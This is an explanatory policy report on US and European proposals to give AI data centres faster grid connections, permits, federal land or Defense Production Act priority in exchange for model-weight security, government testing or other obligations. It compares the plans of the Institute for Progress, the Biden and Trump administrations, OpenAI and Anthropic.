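# Proposals to trade fast-tracked power and permits for high-security AI data centers

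## What is being traded, and why would either side want it?

An AI data center in the United States needs land, permits and a great deal of electricity, and government agencies have some say over each. Since January 2025, policy researchers, AI companies and US officials have proposed a bargain in which the government helps a data center open sooner and the company accepts obligations in return, such as guarding its AI models against theft, letting government staff test them, or reporting on its work. Some of the plans spell out that exchange, while others include both speed and security as goals but ask nothing of the company.

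A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers. A *frontier* AI data center is one in which a company could train a model about as capable as the best in existence at the time. President Biden's Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), uses a similar definition. The computing capacity needed to qualify is rising quickly. The largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites through satellite images and permit records.

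Analysts usually compare the sites by electrical power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) for the computing hardware alone in November 2026. Including cooling, Epoch's usual multiplier of 1.2 for Amazon sites would bring the campus to roughly 1,240 MW at its peak. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch expects about four in five of its capacity estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should pass 2,200 MW in 2028.

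The power used by AI clusters has grown steeply, even by the standards of people who predicted it. In early 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took around 30 MW. It described a 5,000 MW cluster as about 50 times larger than the biggest then running. A cluster of that size would now be about five times larger than New Carlisle.

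### Why power and approvals take longer than the building

The largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but connecting a new facility to the grid can take four to ten years in many regions (World Economic Forum, 2026). This step, called *interconnection*, includes the approvals and equipment needed to join a power plant or a large user of electricity to the grid. Rob Gramlich, who runs the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Osmonbekov (2026) that it is slow because a utility has to make sure thousands of connected parts will still work together, and because American utilities had fallen out of practice after 25 years of little growth in demand. Some data centers may have to accept a provisional connection, which the utility can interrupt when the grid is short of power.

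New power plants also wait to connect to the grid. Those that began operating in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 4.8 years in the queue, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). That median counts only plants that reached operation. Of the capacity that applied between 2000 and 2020, only 13 percent had come online by the end of 2025, the American Public Power Association reported from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory data.

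A company can try to get around the queue with *on-site generation*, meaning power plants beside the data center. Many plan to burn gas, but the Institute for Progress cited reports in early 2025 that GE Vernova, the world's largest maker of gas turbines, had sold out beyond 2030. The International Energy Agency's satellite tracking, described in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, shows that many on-site gas projects are still at an early stage. Large, rapid swings in an AI data center's power demand also strain the equipment supplying it.

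These waits seem inconsistent with Epoch's two-year figure, probably in part because of what Epoch counts. It measures from empty land and lists a planned site only once construction has begun, so its figure leaves out any years a company spent looking for power beforehand, as well as sites that never found any.

Approvals cause a separate delay. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions, such as leasing federal land for a data center, before committing to them. The most thorough review, an environmental impact statement, took a median of 2.2 years for those finished in 2024, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). The least demanding is the *categorical exclusion*, for classes of action that do not normally have a significant effect on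 the environment. Agencies complete one in days or weeks, according to *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026). An exclusion could therefore in theory save about two years for a project that would otherwise need a full statement.

In practice it may be worth less. A project on private land, with no federal money or permit, generally falls outside NEPA. Zapatka and Landau also found that 91 percent of the energy-related reviews in their data were already categorical exclusions, although agencies tended to keep the longer studies for larger projects, which would include a gigawatt campus. In *Compute in America*, a talk on the Institute for Progress plan, Datta (2025) argues that the main problem is the risk of lawsuits, which leads agencies to pad their reviews to protect themselves. Datta's example is the Cardinal Hickory transmission line, which had its first local and federal approvals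 by 2020, but litigation delayed its completion until 2024.

Building on federal land can therefore subject a project to a law that would not apply on a private site. The Institute for Progress criticized Biden's order for opening federal land without dealing with the resulting permitting problems. Federal land and a categorical exclusion are worth more together than separately.

### What a thief would get

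Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called the *model weights*, until the model gives useful outputs. The data center, chips and electricity are all used to produce these weights. The weights are also easy to carry, because a trillion of them at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a drive from an electronics shop.

A rival state or company that copies a model's weights gets the finished model, the product of the developer's whole investment, but not the data center, the staff or the ability to train the next model. It still needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than the developer needed to make it; the Institute for Progress calls the necessary investment "relatively modest". The owner may not notice the theft, because the original weights are still there.

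An AI company has its own reasons to prevent theft of its model weights, but the Institute for Progress argues that it will spend too little on defenses against state hackers because competitors who skip the expense can move faster. The government therefore wants more security than companies will provide on their own. The companies want to connect their data centers to power sooner. Electricity makes up only around 5 percent of the cost of owning an AI data center, by the institute's estimate, and the chips stay useful for about four years, so a late connection costs a company much more than a high power bill.

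### What each side can put on the table

The government's half of the exchange, going by the proposals and orders of 2025 and 2026, could include:

- Land. President Trump's Executive Order 14318, in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), told the Departments of the Interior and Energy to offer sites and the Department of Defense to lease land on military bases.
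- Permits. Agencies can write new categorical exclusions, issue one nationwide permit for a common type of construction near water, or publish a timetable for a project's reviews.
- Loans and other finance. Trump's order lists loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output in advance.
- Priority for scarce equipment. Datta suggested using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president move some orders ahead of others, to get gas turbines to AI data centers.
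- Help with grid connection. Officials can pick sites near transmission lines with spare capacity, or at retiring coal plants that already have a connection. Regulators can also change the rules. In June 2026, as the Department of Energy (2026) announced with approval, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission told six regional grid operators to justify or reform their terms for connecting data centers.

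The company's half could include:

- Weight security, through cyber, physical, personnel and supply-chain protection.
- Evaluation access, which lets government staff test a model for dangerous capabilities, often before release. Biden's order assigned this work to the AI Safety Institute at the standards agency NIST, which the Commerce Department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.
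- Reporting, for instance on who has invested in the site or in the models running there.
- National-security use of the models. Biden's order had companies commit, where appropriate, to selling the government access on terms no worse than the market's.
- Things that have nothing to do with AI risk. Biden wanted new clean power to match each data center's consumption and a plan to offer spare computing capacity to small firms. A military base might want a tenant whose power plant can keep the base running through a blackout.

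That last group matters more than it may seem to, because a company will accept only so much burden in exchange for speed, and every obligation adds to it. The Institute for Progress wanted stricter security than Biden did, and it also wanted to drop the clean-power rule because it thought gas turbines would have to supply much of the power in the near term.

Some of the government's offers are also hard to trade because it can't easily withhold them from a company with poor security. An agency can refuse to give such a company a lease, but if a regulator improves the grid connection rules for everyone, that company benefits too. The government therefore has less to bargain with when it gives more help to all data centers alike.

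"The company" in these trades is also often several companies. A *data-center developer* finances and builds the facility, an *operator* runs it, and a *tenant* rents computing capacity inside. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data center and Anthropic as its user. In such an arrangement, the firm that needs the land and power does not own the weights that the government wants to protect. A government lease with the owner protects those weights only if the owner passes the security obligations on to the tenant.

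### Condition, preference or no link

Plans that mention both fast permits and security can work quite differently. A simple way to tell them apart is to ask what happens to a company that refuses the security measures.

Security is a *condition* if a company that doesn't provide it loses the government's help. The Institute for Progress's proposed Special Compute Zones would offer financing and quick permits only to companies that commit to protecting their models. Biden's order also made security a condition of its leases. It told the Secretaries of Defense and Energy to require every company on the sites to follow security standards covering model weights, and to have owners and operators sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute on evaluations. The instruction applied only as far as the secretaries' legal authority and the public interest allowed.

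Security is a *preference* if weaker security only puts a company at a disadvantage against its competitors. Biden's order also included a preference of this kind, which applied before anyone signed a lease. The secretaries were to choose among applicants based on at least 16 considerations, including proposed safety and security measures, financing, labor standards, water use and experience with similar projects. An applicant with a middling security plan could make up for it on other considerations. If the order had contained only this list, a company could have won a site without meeting any particular security standard.

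If nothing happens to the company, there is *no link*, even if a document discusses permitting and security together. One heading in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 promises streamlined permitting "while Guaranteeing Security", and another calls for high-security data centers, but those data centers are for the military and the intelligence agencies. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *‘America’s AI Action Plan’ Encourages Reforms for Rapid Data Center Buildout*, lists the plan's permitting help for commercial projects separately, and nothing in that list depends on how a company protects its weights. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classes the plan as applying mainly to the government, not to private companies.

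Trump's order of the same day, which revoked Biden's, includes national security among its criteria but does not require it. A data center project qualifies for help if it meets any one of four conditions: it protects national security, its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, it adds more than 100 MW of demand, or one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. A frontier site qualifies on size alone, so a company that declined every security measure would lose nothing under the order's terms.

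The test applies to each obligation separately. A lease can have many conditions about rent, clean power or backup electricity and still have no link to weight security or evaluation access. The last column of the table covers only those two obligations. The *host agency* is the federal agency that owns the land and signs the lease.

| Date | Proposal or program | Author | Condition, preference or neither |
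|---|---|---|---|
| January 14, 2025 | Executive Order 14141, on leasing federal land for frontier AI data centers | President Biden | Condition in the leases; preference in choosing the winners |
| Early 2025 | Special Compute Zones | Institute for Progress | Condition |
| July 23, 2025 | America's AI Action Plan | White House | Neither |
| July 23, 2025 | Executive Order 14318, on permits, finance and land for data centers | President Trump | Neither |
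| From July 2025 | Federal land offers under Order 14318 | Host agencies: Energy, Interior and Defense | Neither in the order, which leaves the lease terms to each agency |
| June 18, 2026 | Orders to six grid operators on connecting data centers | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | Neither |

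## What did policy researchers propose?

In early 2025, the Institute for Progress set out a detailed version of the bargain in the last part of the series *Compute in America*. It proposed *Special Compute Zones*, regions where the federal government would help companies build very large AI training clusters quickly and, in return, require them to protect the models they train there. The institute was writing for the new Trump administration and limited the plan to steps a president could try without a new law, so much of it relies on a 1950 statute.

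### The case for buying security with speed

The argument has four steps:

1. AI companies are racing one another, so a company that pays alone for protection against state hackers falls behind.
2. If a foreign state steals a model, much of the harm lands on the public, so the company's own losses don't give it enough reason to pay.
3. Faster access to electricity is the most valuable thing the government can offer these companies.
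4. The government should therefore make security the price of that help, so that spending on security becomes a sensible commercial decision.

Economists would call this a market failure because companies acting sensibly for themselves leave the public with less security than it would want to pay for.

It is not clear that the race between AI companies keeps their security low. The institute cites a 2024 report from RAND, a policy research organization, which compared the companies' practices with the measures needed against different kinds of attacker. RAND concluded that stopping the most sophisticated attackers would take investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be." That is evidence that companies spend too little, but it doesn't show why. The institute also attributes low security to a lack of expertise, saying that private companies generally can't stop the best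 state hackers without help from the intelligence agencies. Faster permits wouldn't provide that expertise, so if it is the main shortage, the government also has to share what it knows.

The claim about public harm is strongest for a model that could help someone build weapons or attack computer networks, because that harm never appears in the company's accounts. The claim is weaker when theft only gives a rival a head start. If another company publishes the weights of a similar model six months later, the thief has gained six months. How much the public should pay for weight security therefore depends on how far the best private models are ahead of the best published ones.

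Even if all of this is right, the government doesn't necessarily have to offer companies anything in exchange for security. A race is also a good reason for an ordinary legal requirement, since no American company would fall behind its American rivals by meeting a standard that applied to all of them. Senator Mark Warner took that route in 2026. According to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, Warner's bills would impose federal oversight on frontier models and the data centers behind them, and would require AI companies to give the National Security Agency access to the models. Security would be a duty under these bills, even for a company that wants nothing from the government. The drawback is that Congress has to pass them, whereas a bargain needs only a company for which the speed is worth more than the cost of the security.

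The trade also works only if the company has no easier offer elsewhere. The institute warned that Gulf states were courting AI companies with cheap fossil power and sovereign wealth fund money. A company that can get power quickly in Abu Dhabi has less reason to accept strict obligations in Nevada. But the institute argued that the United States has better engineers, intelligence agencies that can deter theft, and no limits on importing its own chips. The last advantage has since shrunk. The institute cited the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which capped the number of chips that many foreign data centers could receive, but the US government had dropped the rule by the time the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wrote *AI data centres in Europe* later that year.

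### What would go into a zone

Each zone would have room for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts (GW), and the institute imagined tens to hundreds of gigawatts across the country. Companies can train models wherever they find power, so the zones could go where building is easiest: federal land that local governments have little control over, sites with nuclear plants or retiring coal plants, and areas with good geothermal resources. In early 2025, 74 coal plants with a combined capacity of 35 GW were due to close by the end of 2029. That would be enough for seven 5 GW clusters if companies could use every plant, though the institute noted that coal pollutes heavily.

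*Establishing Special Compute Zones* (Fist, 2025) is a shorter version by one of the institute's researchers. It argues that the help should go to places rather than single projects because fewer people would have to agree before construction starts and companies could share the cost of electrical equipment.

The 5 GW minimum is still far above the capacity of any data center now running, including New Carlisle. If the government had applied its security conditions only to clusters of the size the institute described, they would not have covered any frontier data center that has opened since.

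To run the program, the president would appoint an "AI data center czar" who knows the federal bureaucracy, the energy industry and private business. The czar would coordinate the agencies that control land, loans and permits, and lead the security work. Combining these jobs in one office makes sense because an agency like the Bureau of Land Management, which knows a lot about geothermal leases, has no particular reason to know how to protect an AI model.

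The agencies would then list what they could offer: unused federal land, old power plants that qualify for Department of Energy loans, and land already disturbed by industry, where environmental review can be quicker. The institute's example is the Hanford site in Washington State, which once made plutonium for nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy leases part of it to Energy Northwest, a utility that runs a nuclear plant there. Amazon has paid for a study with the utility on small reactors.

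The institute proposed new categorical exclusions from full NEPA review for early work that has little or no physical effect, such as design, test drilling and ordering parts. The Department of Energy has to finish the full review before it can release any money from a federal loan, so a company seeking a loan for a small nuclear reactor may first have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on design, siting and licensing. The exclusions would let the department pay in installments as the project reached agreed milestones. They would not exempt a whole 5 GW campus from NEPA review. The Department of the Interior and the Department of Agriculture's rural utility lender already have similar exclusions for routine finance.

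Federal loans could take some of the risk out of building new power plants. The institute agrees that the companies being offered the loans, some of the richest in the world, have the cash, but says that they have mostly left this risk to others. A gas plant may take close to 20 years to pay for itself, about five times as long as the chips last, so the data center's owner can move on long before the plant's investors recover their money. New technologies carry further risks. NuScale, the first company to get US approval for a small reactor design, lost its customers, a group of Utah utilities, after rising costs pushed its proposed price up by half. Tech companies also tend to promise to buy power at a fixed price, which doesn't help a developer that can't raise the money to build a plant.

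Most of these tools are still available. A president can appoint a coordinator or order an inventory at any time. Agencies can still adopt each other's categorical exclusions because that power comes from a 2023 law, not from the NEPA regulations that the White House Council on Environmental Quality rescinded in 2025.

The rescission did remove two rules that the institute had planned to use. One let an agency make alternative arrangements for environmental review in an emergency, as the Department of Defense did during the Gulf War in 1990. The other let agencies keep their reviews of classified projects from the public, which the institute thought would also make it harder for opponents to sue. An agency that wants either power now needs authority from its own procedures or another law. The secrecy rule would have suited a commercial data center poorly anyway, because the building would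 be visible in satellite images.

### The Defense Production Act

The institute's most ambitious tool is the Defense Production Act. As the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains, Title I lets the president require companies to fill certain orders first. Title III lets the president use loans, loan guarantees and purchases to expand the supply of things needed for national defense. The institute thinks AI data centers qualify because the military increasingly depends on commercial AI, and because the Act's definition of national defense includes energy production and construction.

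Under Title I, officials could put a priority rating on an order for gas turbines, transformers or switchgear, and the manufacturer would have to fill that order before its ordinary ones. The priority can also extend to components and raw materials, such as the silicon steel in transformer cores. Ratings would suit a bargain well because officials could refuse them to companies with poor security. But a rating doesn't increase the supply of turbines. If the largest manufacturer has sold out beyond 2030, each turbine that reaches a data center early delays one for a utility or factory. And if officials rate every data center's order, none of them moves very far up the queue.

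The institute was interested in Title III because it allows lending "without regard to the limitations of existing law," which the institute reads as a possible way around environmental review. On that reading, an agency could shorten or waive the NEPA process for an important data center, and might even override local zoning and state environmental rules. The institute admits that this would break with practice, because projects under the Act have so far had to undergo NEPA reviews, which federal regulations required.

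An untested waiver is a weak basis for promising speed. Datta argues that the risk of lawsuits is the main cause of delay, and a company that broke ground under such a waiver would increase that risk. The institute expected judges to defer to the government on national security, citing *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii*, a 1981 Supreme Court decision. In that case the Navy could neither confirm nor deny that it planned to store nuclear weapons at a site in Hawaii, so the court could not examine whether it had complied with NEPA. A company's plan to open a data center is not secret in this way. The institute's suggestion for the Endangered Species Act has a stronger legal basis, because that law explicitly exempts projects that the Secretary of Defense finds necessary for national security.

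Money is another limit. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Defense Production Act since fiscal year 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service, and $10 billion of that was for the pandemic. By comparison, the Vogtle nuclear project in Georgia went over budget by $17 billion. The same appropriation can fund more in loans than in grants because the government expects to get most of the loaned money back, but the president must normally notify Congress before lending more than $50 million in total.

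The Trump administration has since used Title III for energy, but more for fuel than for data centers. In April 2026 the president declared natural gas pipelines, processing and storage essential to national defense. In October the Department of Energy announced up to $150 million for oil refineries in *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). Later that month, Roll Call reported in *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) that money had also gone to a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

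These decisions support the institute's view that the Act can cover energy projects. They also support the complaint in Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, that presidents of both parties have used the Act to subsidize favored industries. In a security bargain, officials with the discretion to refuse help to a company with weak defenses could also refuse it to one they dislike. A company will hesitate to spend heavily on security if it doubts that the government will keep its side of the deal.

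The Act may not be available for long, either. It lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The law firm Haynes Boone explains that agencies can't issue new contracts with priority ratings during a lapse. Congress revived the Act, then extended it again through a stopgap funding law in September 2026. That extension lasts only until December 11, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026).

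A House bill would extend the Act to September 2031. A committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but no senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August. The bill would also limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Gas turbines for data centers might still qualify because President Trump declared a national energy emergency in 2025, but only while that declaration lasts. A company that relied on a priority rating to order turbines for 2029 would need Congress to extend the Act and the next president to keep the declaration in force.

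### What the companies would owe

In return for this help, the builders, operators and users of the data centers would have to invest in enough supply-chain, personnel, hardware and network security to stop the most sophisticated attackers. Tenants that own the models would be covered as users. The institute named seven existing standards that the companies should meet.

| Standard | Issued by | What it was written to protect |
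|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, Level 3 | Department of Defense | Sensitive but unclassified information held by defense contractors, against state-backed hackers |
| Zero Trust Maturity Model, "Optimal" level | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | Sensitive data and applications, by giving each user only the access a task requires |
| FedRAMP, High baseline | FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services | Highly sensitive unclassified government data in commercial clouds |
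| Secure Software Development Framework | NIST | Software, against flaws that enter during development |
| AI addendum to the Secure Software Development Framework | NIST | AI models with both civilian and military uses, during development |
| SP 800-171 | NIST | Sensitive but unclassified government information on outside organizations' computers |
| FIPS 140-3 | NIST | Equipment that encrypts and handles sensitive data |

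The Defense Department's certification builds on SP 800-171, so those two items on the list overlap. Only the AI addendum deals specifically with AI models. Most of the others protect information such as documents and records, which an organization can keep encrypted until someone needs to read them. Model weights are harder to protect this way, because they have to be in use on many chips whenever the company trains or runs the model.

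The institute acknowledged the gap. It called the standards a useful baseline but wrote that they "do not provide a complete and well-targeted set of security measures" against the most sophisticated attackers. A company could therefore meet all seven and still fall short of the goal. The institute wanted the government to make up the difference with nine kinds of help:

- Contacts in the intelligence agencies who would warn companies about weaknesses that could allow theft, sabotage or disruption.
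- A working group of officials and companies on AI infrastructure security.
- A counterintelligence playbook and a monitoring system for detecting state attacks on AI data centers.
- Advice on designing secure data centers and the networks between them.
- A study by NIST of where current hardware standards fall short.
- A *red team*, meaning a group of friendly hackers, drawn from military and intelligence agencies, who would regularly attack the data centers to find weaknesses.
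- Background checks on people with access to sensitive hardware or data.
- Tracking and guarding of equipment shipments, and inspection of devices before they enter a data center.
- Research on more secure AI hardware, including ways to keep data protected while a large cluster is working on it.

The red team may be the most useful of these for enforcing a bargain. An auditor can check whether a company meets a written standard, but the best evidence that the company can stop skilled attackers is that skilled attackers have tried and failed. However, the institute presents the red team as a service and attaches no penalty to failing its tests. A contract would need to set a deadline for fixing the problems the red team found and a consequence for missing that deadline.

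The institute also argues that attaching security conditions to federal money is not unusual. Companies that took semiconductor subsidies under the CHIPS Act had to show how they would protect their manufacturing secrets and certify that they would not expand certain advanced production or research in countries such as China. The Commerce Department can demand regular reports and take the money back from a company that breaks the terms. Federal grants for the electric grid have come with cybersecurity conditions since at least 2009, when a program for "smart" grids required each recipient to have a cybersecurity plan.

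These precedents make the principle seem safe, but they required less. A grid company could satisfy the 2009 program with a good plan, whereas the institute wants protection that would hold against the best hackers in the world. The government can also penalize a company under the CHIPS Act by asking for its money back, but it can't take back two years of saved time. Of the institute's tools, a long loan would come closest to the CHIPS model, because the lender could write continuing security obligations into it. A priority order gives the government little leverage over a company once the turbines have arrived.

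### How others changed the bargain

Fist's shorter version kept security as a condition but replaced the list of seven standards with a call for the government to develop better specifications quickly. That avoids asking companies to meet standards that the institute itself considered incomplete, but a company can't judge whether a deal is worth taking until the security requirements are written.

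Other groups adopted the idea of special zones without the security condition. In spring 2025 the Department of Energy asked for ideas on building AI data centers on its land, which it aimed to have operating by the end of 2027. C3 Solutions, a conservative energy and climate group, replied that the department should create Special Compute Zones there, and summarized its reply in *Prioritizing Speed-to-Power for AI Infrastructure on DOE Land*. The department could override other permitting authorities in a zone and would have six months to decide on a permit, with a presumption in favor of approval. Companies would earn awards for reaching milestones, starting with at least 5 MW in operation and ending with several gigawatts after five to ten years, and would pay penalties for delay.

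C3 Solutions named no security condition, and its approach would leave little room for one. It wanted the time to full power to be the chief consideration, "if not all-surpassing." A company under that system would lose an award if it stopped construction to replace suspicious equipment. Milestone awards could also encourage security if one of the milestones were a successful security test.

CFG, meanwhile, proposed a European Union law that would require most member states to set up at least one zone. CFG credits the zones' name to a 2024 proposal for Britain by Wiseman, McClements and Horsley, which predates the American plan. Authorities would have 180 days to decide on permits, compared with more than 24 months in most member states. If they missed the deadline, the project would be approved automatically. Each zone would start with 200 MW of power and grow to between 500 and 1,000 MW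 by 2030, so even a full-sized zone would have at most a fifth of the capacity of the smallest American one.

CFG proposed three tiers of protection based on RAND's Security Levels, which run from SL1 (defense against amateurs) to SL5 (defense against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states). Tier A roughly matches SL1 to SL2 and would cover most commercial work. Tier B matches SL2 to SL3 and is designed for sensitive uses such as training large models. Tier C matches SL3 to SL4 and would cover defense, elections and essential public services. Every zone would have to support Tier A, and larger countries and those with critical infrastructure would also have to support the higher tiers.

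Every European zone would therefore require basic security, but not strong security. Even a zone that can support Tier B wouldn't necessarily require its tenants to use it. Under CFG's plan, the stricter rules would apply only to uses on a list that the European Commission would keep up to date. For the first version, CFG suggested public health, elections and advanced defense analysis. Unless the Commission added the training of frontier models, a company could train one under Tier A, which protects against opportunistic hackers. CFG defends the narrow list as a way to avoid needless costs, which makes more sense for a hospital's scheduling software than for a frontier model whose weights a foreign government might want to steal. Even Tier C would fall short of SL5, the level closest to the American goal of stopping the most sophisticated attackers.

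### The objection from AI Now

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, opposes special zones for data centers altogether. In *Oppose State “Special Economic Zones”*, it argues that states have long given companies generous tax breaks for investing in particular areas, and that the zones give residents no way to hold anyone to account and rarely benefit them. It also wants states to exclude data centers from existing zone laws that offer favorable tax treatment.

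A supporter of Special Compute Zones could reply that the tax complaint is about a different kind of zone. The Institute for Progress proposes giving companies loans, permits and equipment, but requires something in return. Its categorical exclusions would leave other environmental laws, such as the Clean Water Act, in force. The intended benefit is also national, because preventing a foreign state from stealing a dangerous model makes people everywhere safer, whether or not the data center brings many jobs to the county.

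The complaint about accountability is harder to answer. The Institute for Progress counts limited local control among the attractions of federal land. It suggests that the government could override zoning rules if necessary, and it recommends secret reviews partly because they would hamper opponents in court. Residents would have less say in such a zone than in an ordinary one with tax breaks. Supporters could meet much of this objection by giving up the zoning override and the secret reviews. They would lose little, since the legal basis for both is untested or weakened and neither protects a model from theft.

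In *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters*, AI Now proposes that companies using federal land be required to take part in state utility planning, including studies of what a data center would cost local electricity customers. Their data centers would also have to run on new renewable power at every hour of the day, with no oil, gas or nuclear energy. These terms would rule out the gas turbines that the Institute for Progress considers essential in the near term and the small reactors it hopes will follow.

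## What have AI companies asked for, and what did they offer in return?

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each asked the US government for more electricity and faster permits, including for projects on federal land. Both also wanted the government to help protect AI models from theft and to test them for dangerous capabilities, but neither company proposed making faster power conditional on security or testing. OpenAI did offer other things in exchange for help, which give some idea of the obligations a company will accept.

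### OpenAI's economic zones

Eight days after the November 2024 US election, OpenAI (2024) proposed *AI Economic Zones*. The federal government would create them with the states and give the states incentives to approve AI infrastructure faster, including solar farms, wind farms and restarted nuclear reactors. OpenAI also asked for a law to expand power lines, fiber and gas pipelines. It wanted the government to commit to buying energy from new plants, which would reduce the risk for private investors.

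In return, a state that subsidized or otherwise supported a project could require the company to set aside some of the computing capacity for public universities. Kansas, for example, might use its share to apply AI to farming. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said at a Washington seminar that local startups and businesses could also receive capacity, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. A month earlier, OpenAI (2024) had described work with outside experts on the jobs and growth that 5 GW data centers could bring to different parts of the country.

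The university share was a real exchange, because a state could withhold support from a company that refused. But it would mainly win over people who live near a data center and would not make a model harder to steal. OpenAI didn't say how large the share should be.

OpenAI soon separated the two halves of this exchange. Its *AI in America* (2025), published that January, recommends both the zones and a requirement to give universities computing capacity, but the requirement no longer depends on the zones. In June, *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) described grants of computing capacity that OpenAI would make in exchange for research incentives or matching grants from federal and state governments. OpenAI also suggested local trusts, modeled partly on Alaska's oil fund, that could give residents a share of a data center's profits.

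### What OpenAI would trade for testing and flexibility

OpenAI asked for legal relief in exchange for model testing. In January 2025 it proposed that AI companies voluntarily work with national security agencies to test their models. In return, federal law would override state rules on the same risks, which lawyers call *preemption*. In a March submission to the White House science office, Lehane (2025) also asked for protection from liability and cited 781 AI bills that state legislators had already introduced that year.

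The same submission asked for help with infrastructure in a separate chapter. Lehane wanted new categorical exclusions or a national security waiver from NEPA, tax incentives for the zones, and priority under the Defense Production Act for orders of gas turbines, transformers and switchgear. The Institute for Progress' *Special Compute Zones* plan also proposed this priority for orders, but in exchange for security commitments.

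By October 2025 OpenAI's request had grown. Lehane (2025) asked the science office to set a national target of 100 GW of new generating capacity a year, about twice the 51 GW that the United States added in 2024. The target covered the whole economy, not just AI; Stargate, OpenAI's data center program, had nearly 7 GW planned. OpenAI still offered testing, now through CAISI, in exchange for liability protection and preemption.

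Preemption may be harder for the government to deliver than land because it requires an act of Congress, as Lehane acknowledged in March, whereas a president can offer federal sites without one. If Congress granted preemption, the government would get testing in return and could ask for something else in exchange for permits and power.

OpenAI came closest to accepting an obligation in exchange for speed when it wrote about the grid. In *Electrons Are Destiny* (September 2025), it committed to working with utilities to cut its electricity use at peak times. It was already using and designing systems that could take training runs offline at short notice. It also urged regulators to speed up connections for data centers that join such programs, which would make flexibility a condition of the faster connection.

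This condition is easier to agree on than security for model weights. A utility can check compliance by reading a meter, and meeting the condition eases the shortage of grid capacity that causes the delay. A utility gains no comparable benefit when a customer protects a model from foreign hackers, so the federal government would have to require that protection itself.

### Anthropic's separate requests

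In a March submission to the same White House office, Anthropic (2025) said it expected that training a single frontier model would take about 5 GW by 2027, and suggested a national target of 50 GW of additional power for AI by that year. To reach it, Anthropic asked that agencies speed up permitting and enforce permit deadlines, approve transmission lines faster, and look for federal property that could hold both power plants and data centers.

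In a separate chapter on security, Anthropic wanted NIST to write cyber and physical security standards specifically for the clusters that train and run AI models. It also wanted technical standards for *confidential computing*, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip is working on it. These standards would address the gap that the Institute for Progress had found in existing ones. As an incentive, Anthropic suggested that the government could require enhanced security for the AI systems it buys.

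That would make security a condition for getting government contracts instead of power. It would probably give the government less leverage, because every frontier AI company needs electricity, but one with few federal customers could refuse the condition without losing much business. The requirement might also cover only the systems that serve the government, and not the cluster where the company trains its next model.

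On testing, Anthropic asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, with which it already had a voluntary agreement. It went further than OpenAI by saying that companies like itself should have to test their models if evidence showed critical national security risks. This legal duty would apply whether or not a company had received help with a data center.

Anthropic did connect power to security by warning that a domestic power shortage could push AI companies to train models or store weights in authoritarian countries with cheap energy, where the weights would be easier to steal. On this view, supplying power faster is itself a security measure. The argument is a good reason to build in the United States rather than in those countries, but it doesn't show that a US site would be secure enough against the best state hackers.

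Anthropic's most detailed infrastructure plan, *Build AI in America* (July 2025), set a target of at least 50 GW for AI by 2028. The plan also moved the 5 GW training run back to 2028. Frontier training alone would take 20 to 25 GW, since a handful of companies would each need a 5 GW site.

Anthropic wanted the Departments of Defense and Energy to lease land for data centers in the western states, near Bureau of Land Management land that could supply the power. A project on federal land needs a NEPA review but avoids state and local zoning. Anthropic considered this worthwhile because the federal government can speed up its own reviews but has little control over a county's. Before choosing sites, agencies could complete a *programmatic review*, a reusable general study of data centers' environmental effects. In Anthropic's illustrative timetable, agencies would pick the sites and companies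 by December 2025 and finish the NEPA work by June 2026, and the data centers would be ready by early 2028.

Grid connections for power plants would have to take two to three years instead of four to six. Anthropic suggested two legal tools as a last resort if utilities couldn't meet that timeline. The president could use the Defense Production Act to require connections for frontier training sites, or the Secretary of Energy could order temporary connections under the Federal Power Act and renew the order every 90 days.

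Anthropic proposed that data-center developers, not ordinary electricity customers, pay for new transmission lines. It also wanted cybersecurity requirements for imported grid equipment, which suppliers would have to meet. But it did not propose requiring companies that lease federal land to protect their model weights or admit government testers, although Biden's order had attached both obligations to such leases. An official could therefore have adopted the whole plan without getting either obligation. The omission doesn't mean that Anthropic opposed such terms, since it had argued for better security and testing only four months before.

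### Cloud companies and data-center developers

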